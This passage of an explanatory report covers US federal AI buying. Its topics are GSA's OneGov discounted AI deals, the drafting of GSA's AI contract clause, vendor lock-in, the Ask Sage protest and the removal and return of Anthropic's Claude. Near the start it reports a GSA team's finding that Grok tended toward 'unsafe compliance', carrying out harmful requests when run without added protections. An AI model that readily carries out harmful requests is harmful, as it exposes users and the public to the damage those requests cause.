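Asked about a hypothetical model trained on conservative ideology, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators that it would violate the order if it "wasn't truth-seeking or accurate". The coalition overstated this answer when it claimed he had already confirmed that Grok's behaviour broke the order. He did not say that Grok had failed that standard. The case for publishing GSA's assessment doesn't depend on his answer, because without the results nobody outside the agency can judge what "met its guidelines" means.

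In late February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team studying AI had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety failures. The team found that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to carry out harmful requests when it ran without added protections. People familiar with the matter said Grok had stayed off USAi largely because of safety concerns. Officials had nevertheless been told to display xAI's logo on the platform, which then offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

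Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's buying arm, replied that the agency had followed its procedures and stood by its "determination to keep it on schedule". He probably meant GSA's Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The next month, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited GSA's concerns in a letter to the Defense Secretary objecting to a reported decision to let xAI into the military's classified systems (Warren, 2026).

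The two accounts of GSA's testing can both be true, since Grok 4 may have passed with protections in place and failed without them, or the team may have examined different versions. But an agency that connects Grok to its own software may have to supply the protections itself, so it needs to know how the model behaves without them. GSA has described its method and announced that Grok passed, but no published scores, test questions or pass marks have been found.

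Even on GSA's account, its decisions were inconsistent. Agencies were meant to try models on USAi before buying them, but GSA offered Grok for purchase without offering a trial there, even though a trial mattered most for Grok.

### The contract terms for AI

On 6 March 2026, GSA published a first draft of standard terms for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The government would own everything its employees entered and everything the system produced from it. Suppliers could not use that material to improve models for other customers or to sell advertising. Their staff could look at it only when strictly necessary, and the supplier would have to log each occasion. Suppliers would also have to report security incidents within 72 hours and delete the data when the contract ended. Terms like these give the government a way to enforce the kind of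 promise GSA makes in its privacy documents.

Two other parts of the draft drew most of the criticism from civil liberties groups. One gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's policies. Anthropic had recently refused to let the military use its models on similar terms, while xAI had agreed to them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told MeriTalk that the draft would make AI tools less safe by forcing them to respond regardless of the risk.

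That was a fair reading, except that suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so a model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests might still have refused them. But suppliers might have had to remove separate filters and usage rules, and GSA's own team had just warned about how Grok behaved without such protections.

The other disputed part was a set of "unbiased AI principles" taken from a July 2025 presidential order against "woke AI". Federal News Network reported in *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) that OMB later told agencies to write the order's demands for truth-seeking and neutrality into their buying policies. Under GSA's draft, suppliers would have had to make commercial efforts to keep their systems truthful and nonpartisan, and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Neutrality is harder for a buyer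 to check than factual accuracy, because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. A supplier that lost its contract for breaking the principles would also have owed the government the reasonable costs of removing its system.

GSA extended the comment period and then issued a new draft in June. The law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a retreat from the "any lawful" licence. GSA also capped the removal costs and gave suppliers a chance to fix problems before it ended a contract.

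*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies still objected. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, said it could not take responsibility for models it did not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to impose a government-wide one. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The draft could have made these developers responsible for protecting government data they may never receive. Both companies had a commercial interest in lighter duties, but they were right that a supplier can protect only the data and systems it controls.

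GSA issued the final clause in late September 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. It used a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its buying regulations before formally rewriting them. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to.

The final clause is narrower than the drafts. It applies when the government buys a language model or a product built around one, but usually not when a contractor uses AI internally. Subcontractors must follow it only if they handle government data, a limit Nvidia had wanted. If GSA ends a contract because the supplier broke the terms, the supplier's bill for removing the system cannot exceed 25% of the order.

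The clause's main addition on data is protection for "government usage context", meaning records of use that reveal how the government works. For example, a sudden rise in an enforcement office's questions about one company could reveal an investigation even if nobody saw the questions. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the definition also covers records that are revealing only when combined. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July and was "obviously thrilled" with the result, as Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’*.

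GSA also removed most of the language on unbiased AI, including the ban on partisan judgments. Suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective and have them acknowledge uncertainty. They still have to provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem.

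Anex-Ries called the final terms "a significant improvement" and thought they left less room for political misuse, but he warned that an official could still read them broadly enough to pressure a supplier. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it. The power to suspend a model at any time makes that fear more serious, because a supplier could lose business without a clear standard to cite in its defense.

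The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of government work. GSA replied that it had been "highly collaborative" and had used the comments to clarify the terms and reduce duplicated compliance work. It still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but as of October it had not announced dates.

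## Discounted AI contracts and dependence on vendors

GSA's AI clause sets rules for suppliers after an agency buys from them. Critics of OneGov worry about the nearly free offers that persuaded agencies to adopt AI tools, and about what the tools will cost once staff rely on them.

### How a OneGov deal works

GSA negotiates a price and common terms for security and performance directly with the company that makes a product, as the agency explained in Nextgov's *A year of OneGov* (2026). GSA then adds the product to its Schedule, where agencies can order it. Several early deals, however, went through Carahsoft, a large reseller. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first AI platform to sign directly with GSA.

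The AI deals were unusual for their low prices. In August 2025 OpenAI offered a year of ChatGPT for $1, and Anthropic did the same for Claude. Google then charged $0.47 for Gemini, and xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months of Grok. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini prices were per agency, however many people used the tool. GSA (2025) advertised Claude at "$1 Per Agency", although *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user. Either price is far below the $20 to $35 per user per month that commercial AI platforms typically cost, according to the lawyer Lotus Bell (2025) in *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*.

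In May 2026 a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, which made them available to about 3.4 million people, whether or not those people used them. An OpenAI spokesperson put the company's users at just over one million, including state and local employees, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

### The case that cheap deals create dependence

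Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who welcomed GSA's final AI clause, argued in a March 2026 paper that discounted contracts can lock agencies in. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," FedScoop quotes her as writing. In her account, a price of $1 makes a new tool look like a low-risk experiment, so an agency has little reason to ask about its lifetime cost. Employees then build their habits and workflows around the tool. When the promotion ends, switching to a rival means undoing months of those habits as well as buying a new licence, so the supplier can ask for more.

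Federal buying rules call part of this "buying-in", which means offering a price below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. Tillipman recommends that agencies settle later prices and exit rights before adoption, while they can still refuse the deal. She thinks the dependence is behavioural rather than technical, and told a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to delete her own Claude account.

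That dependence must vary a great deal with how the AI is used. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up emails can switch to another in an afternoon, while an office that has built software around one company's model could need months to switch. Early use at GSA was mostly basic, but the evidence dates from spring 2025 and concerns GSA's own chatbot.

Mike Horton, acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, told FedScoop that the AI companies wanted him to build "infrastructure and workflows" on their products so that he would be stuck with them when the price rose. He also feared losing control of his contractors, arguing that an agency needs a statement of work written for its own job and the ability to enforce it without going through GSA's contracting officers. Another government AI leader worried about having to call "somebody's voicemail who's not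 in your food chain".

Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA technology buyer, replied that GSA was not a "middle-man for day-to-day product support" and that each agency remained responsible for integration and deployment. OpenAI's head of government sales said that agencies deal directly with the company. These replies address the complaint about customer service but not all of Horton's point about enforcement, because a supplier that is easy to reach can still refuse an agency's requests if the contract was written for the whole government.

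Public Citizen was more concerned about the market. Its *New Federal AI Platform Risks Corporate Capture*, published when USAi opened, called the $1 offers "a market capture strategy" that would make federal workers dependent on a few large companies and shut out smaller rivals. Perplexity's later deal counts against the group's claim that only the biggest companies got a chance, though few start-ups can afford to give their product away to an entire government.

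An earlier free offer worked the way the critics describe. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft gave federal agencies a security upgrade free for a limited time. ProPublica's investigation found that the company had planned the offer to bring in billions of dollars and shut out competitors. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching suppliers was so costly that they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees. Microsoft has said its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent government request for help. In April 2026 ProPublica compared the OneGov deals to this offer and advised agencies to be "wary of freebies". The comparison is useful but imperfect, because security software runs throughout an agency's network, whereas an agency can try two or three chatbots side by side.

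### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage, a competitor that sells an AI platform to government, tried to stop the deals. On 15 August 2025, it filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements with GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts. It later protested Google's agreement too.

Ask Sage argued that a $1 price broke the rules on commercial pricing and that a very low first-year price with no clear price afterwards would weaken later competition. Nicolas Chaillan, the company's chief executive, said in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* that there was "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". The company also said that the products lacked required security authorisations and that GSA had signed with Carahsoft instead of the products' makers, contrary to GSA's own strategy.

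GAO was due to decide by 24 November 2025, but no ruling has surfaced. Agencies were still using the deals in the summer of 2026, so the protest evidently did not end them. The protest's security objection has weakened because ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government received FedRAMP's "Low" authorisation in early 2026. Ask Sage had a commercial reason to complain about rivals that charged almost nothing, but Chaillan was right about the second year. In August 2026, weeks before the deals expired, GSA had still not announced what would replace them.

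### What GAO found about buying AI

An agency negotiates better if it knows which terms and tests worked for other buyers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, all of which predate OneGov. It warned that the 13 purchases do not represent federal buying in general.

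None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI. OMB wanted agencies to share these lessons through an online repository run by GSA, but GSA itself was not prepared to contribute. All four agreed to change their policies.

GAO assessed the USAi team more favorably. According to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, GAO reported that the team had written contract language with clear expectations about data ownership and had tested several AI products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts. k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong* reports that the team also checked whether newer, more expensive models were worth the extra money.

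The same article reports that companies proposed AI licences for the Army's XM-30 vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and looked for other pricing. It had the leverage to do so because it had not yet built the fleet around any company's software. Tillipman wants agencies to negotiate from that position.

### GSA's defence and the savings figure

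GSA argues that agencies had little leverage to lose, because they used to negotiate separately and often paid different prices for the same product. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its buying arm, said that fragmented purchasing leads to duplication and inconsistent terms. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called using OneGov a "no-brainer" when the alternative was 50 agencies negotiating for similar services. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) partly supports this argument, warning that agencies risked overpaying on the Schedule because prices there varied so much.

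GSA also says the short, cheap deals let agencies try AI before committing to a long purchase, and that adding suppliers gives them more choice. Emily Murphy, a former GSA administrator, rejected the idea that the deals hid the cost of integration, because an agency that paid full price for its licences would have to pay for integration too. She told FedScoop that a deal is worthwhile only if the agency needs the product and pays less than it was prepared to.

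The savings GSA reports from OneGov do not necessarily free up money in agencies' budgets. In March 2026, GSA officials claimed $800 million in savings and told MeriTalk that these came largely from "cost avoidance", meaning that agencies paid less than they otherwise might have. Officials claimed $1.6 billion in August. By September, GSA had put the total at about $1.68 billion, of which roughly $1.4 billion came from AI agreements covering some 3.5 million employees.

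GSA's announcement does not explain how the agency calculated the AI savings, which come to $400 per employee. At Bell's commercial prices, one licence costs between $240 and $420 a year. GSA would therefore get about the claimed total by counting the price of one commercial licence for every employee with access, whether or not they used it. If agencies would otherwise have bought licences for only a third of those employees, the same method would give about $470 million.

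An earlier forecast also looks too high. When announcing its Microsoft agreement, GSA (2025) quoted Microsoft's chief executive as saying the deal would save "more than $3 billion in the first year alone". A year later, GSA's total for all OneGov deals was little more than half that.

No independent check of these figures has surfaced. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* included an audit of OneGov's savings and of whether OneGov had measurable targets, but that audit was not among the ten most recent publications the office had listed by 10 November. An independent check would be useful because the inspector general found that GSA had used "flawed methodologies and inaccurate and unsupported information" to declare an earlier programme for collecting price data a success, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s newly expanded acquisition data reporting program is riddled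 with ‘shortcomings’*.

### What happened when the deals ended

The three main AI deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026. OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with one that runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says the company will waive its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and charge half price for usage, with no minimum commitment. OpenAI measures usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

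Anthropic extended its original offer by a month, then also moved to usage charges, with a 40% discount and no minimum. Google has so far kept its price of $0.47 per agency for Gemini, and its second extension holds that price until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

The table shows what the change could mean for a hypothetical agency with 1,000 ChatGPT users. It uses the published licence prices and discount, and assumes that each month 900 people use $5 worth of tokens each and 100 heavy users use $200 worth each, at full price.

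| Yearly cost (illustration) | $1 deal | Full price from October 2026 | OneGov price from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | $1 | $180,000 | $0 |
| 900 light users | Included | $54,000 | $27,000 |
| 100 heavy users | Included | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $1 | $474,000 | $147,000 |

GSA could truthfully say that this agency saves $327,000 a year, although critics could point out that its bill has risen from $1 to $147,000. The heavy users account for about four-fifths of the bill, which would reach $267,000 if they doubled their use. The research firms Gartner and Forrester have warned that usage charges make AI costs hard to predict, as Wilkinson notes. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits. OpenAI has promised usage estimates and spending controls, which should help if agencies have the staff to monitor them.

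Tillipman was right that the price would rise, although a rise was likely from a starting price of $1. The evidence on vendor leverage is more favourable to GSA. OpenAI gave the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, which had not been part of the $1 federal deal. If it had been exploiting federal agencies' dependence, it would have had reason to charge those agencies more than these newer customers. Because there is no minimum, an agency can also cut its bill by using the tool less, and private companies have been moving to usage pricing too.

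But the timing of the renewals gave agencies little chance to look for alternatives. GSA announced OpenAI's new terms three weeks before the old ones ended, and Anthropic's four days before. Google's second extension appeared on GSA's website two days after the previous one expired. An agency that disliked the new terms could hardly have tested a replacement, trained its staff and moved their work in that time. The discounts will also end eventually, and by the end of 2028 agencies will probably rely on these tools much more than they do now.

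USAi also stopped being free in September 2026, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued that agencies still gain because GSA handles the "boring" work of buying and testing, which can save them months. A platform with several companies' models also makes it easier to switch between them. But agencies come to depend on GSA, which can remove a model from every agency at once.

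### The removal and return of Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Schedule the same day and ended its OneGov deal. The Treasury was among the agencies that moved to drop the company, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

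Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used it to help plan a drive on Mars.

On 26 March a federal court in California paused the order, and GSA restored Anthropic to its previous status (GSA, 2026). *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported that by 6 April federal workers were hearing they could use Claude again. *Anthropic Court Ruling Alters Public Sector AI Procurement* (Pease) reported that a judge later permanently barred enforcement of the restrictions.

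The government was able to order agencies to stop using Claude, which is some evidence against severe lock-in, but the interruption lasted only about five weeks, and nobody has published what it cost. Replacing a model can also involve more than buying another licence. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School pointed out that a new vendor's system may detect or miss different things, so an agency that uses AI to check documents would need to test the replacement.

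Anthropic depended on GSA for access to federal customers and lost its main route to them in a day. Agencies lost Anthropic's tool for reasons unrelated to how well it did their work. The president's order would still have applied if each agency had held its own contract, but GSA's central role made the order much quicker to carry out.

Even a supplier that accepts the government's terms can keep considerable control. Tillipman (2026) examined an OpenAI contract that allows any lawful use and found that the company still runs the model in its own cloud, with its own safety systems. She argues that, in practice, those systems could restrict the government more than the written limits Anthropic had wanted. She concludes that the government's more serious failure was that it did not secure adequate audit rights and transparency.
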